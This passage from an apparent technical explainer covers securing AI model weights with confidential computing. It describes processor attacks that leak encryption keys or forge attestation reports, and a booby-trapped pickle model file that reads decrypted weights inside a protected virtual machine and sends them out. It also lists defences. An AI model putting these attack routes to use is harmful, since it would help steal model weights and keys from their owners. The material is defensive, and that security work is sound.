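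Skyfall recovers data that the processor leaves in its cache when a virtual machine fails to start. The researchers used it to obtain a disk-encryption key from a test machine, so a model's key would presumably be at risk too. To make this easier, they modified the test machine to pause while the key was in the processor's registers. They say a real attacker could instead run the virtual machine step by step until that moment.

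Mior requires control of the hypervisor and the BIOS (the software that starts the server), while Skyfall requires only the hypervisor. AMD lists fixes for both, dated August 12, but server owners get them through their manufacturer. AMD planned to give manufacturers the platform firmware for Skyfall in November and for Mior in December, so many servers are probably still vulnerable. Some of the same researchers developed an earlier attack, described in *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde), that also read and changed protected memory and forged reports. Mior is a separate flaw, so the fix for Fabricked doesn't stop it.

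Intel's TDX has also had a weakness that an attacker could exploit with control of the host alone. Intel acknowledges in *TDXRay* (2026) that a malicious host may infer data by observing which parts of memory a program uses and when. It recommends writing software so that its memory access pattern doesn't depend on secret data. Matrix multiplication normally reads every weight in the same order, whatever the weights' values, so this attack probably threatens users' prompts more than the weights.

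For a model owner, a forged report is worse than a leak from one server. The key service would send the model's key to a virtual machine that the attacker controls, without the attacker having to break into the real model server. A few measures reduce the risk:

- The key service can refuse reports from firmware older than the latest fix.
- It can accept only processors that the owner has registered, which makes an attestation key stolen from some other machine useless.
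- It can raise an alarm when it receives more requests than the number of servers would explain.

Even with these flaws, confidential computing makes theft harder. For example, another tenant on the same host who exploited the KVM flaw should find only ciphertext in the memory of a confidential virtual machine.

### A malicious model inside the protected area

Confidential computing keeps the host out of the virtual machine, but it doesn't separate the programs inside from one another. Suppose the owner encrypts the toy pickle that prints a greeting and loads it in a confidential virtual machine with Python's ordinary loader. The measurement matches because it covers the software the virtual machine started with, and the model arrives later. The key service releases the key, the virtual machine decrypts the file, and loading the file prints the greeting.

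Code in a harmful model file would run inside the same virtual machine as the decrypted model. The processor decrypts memory for any code running there, so the attacker's code can read the model, and the key if it is in the same process. If the virtual machine has network access, the code can also send out what it reads. The attestation report stays valid while this happens.

The owner could include the hash of the approved model in the software that the processor measures. The virtual machine would then reject any other file, but it would still run a malicious file that the owner had approved by mistake.

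The decryptor and the loading process must therefore also be separate inside the protected area. They can run under different accounts in the same confidential virtual machine, with the restrictions described above. For higher security, the loading process can run in a second confidential virtual machine that never receives a key from the key service. The decryptor sends it the plaintext of one model over an encrypted connection, and the second machine's firewall blocks all other traffic.

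Confidential computing also makes an attack harder to notice, because security software on the host can't inspect the virtual machine's memory. The owner has to run monitoring inside the virtual machine and send the logs to another machine, where code from a model file can't delete them.
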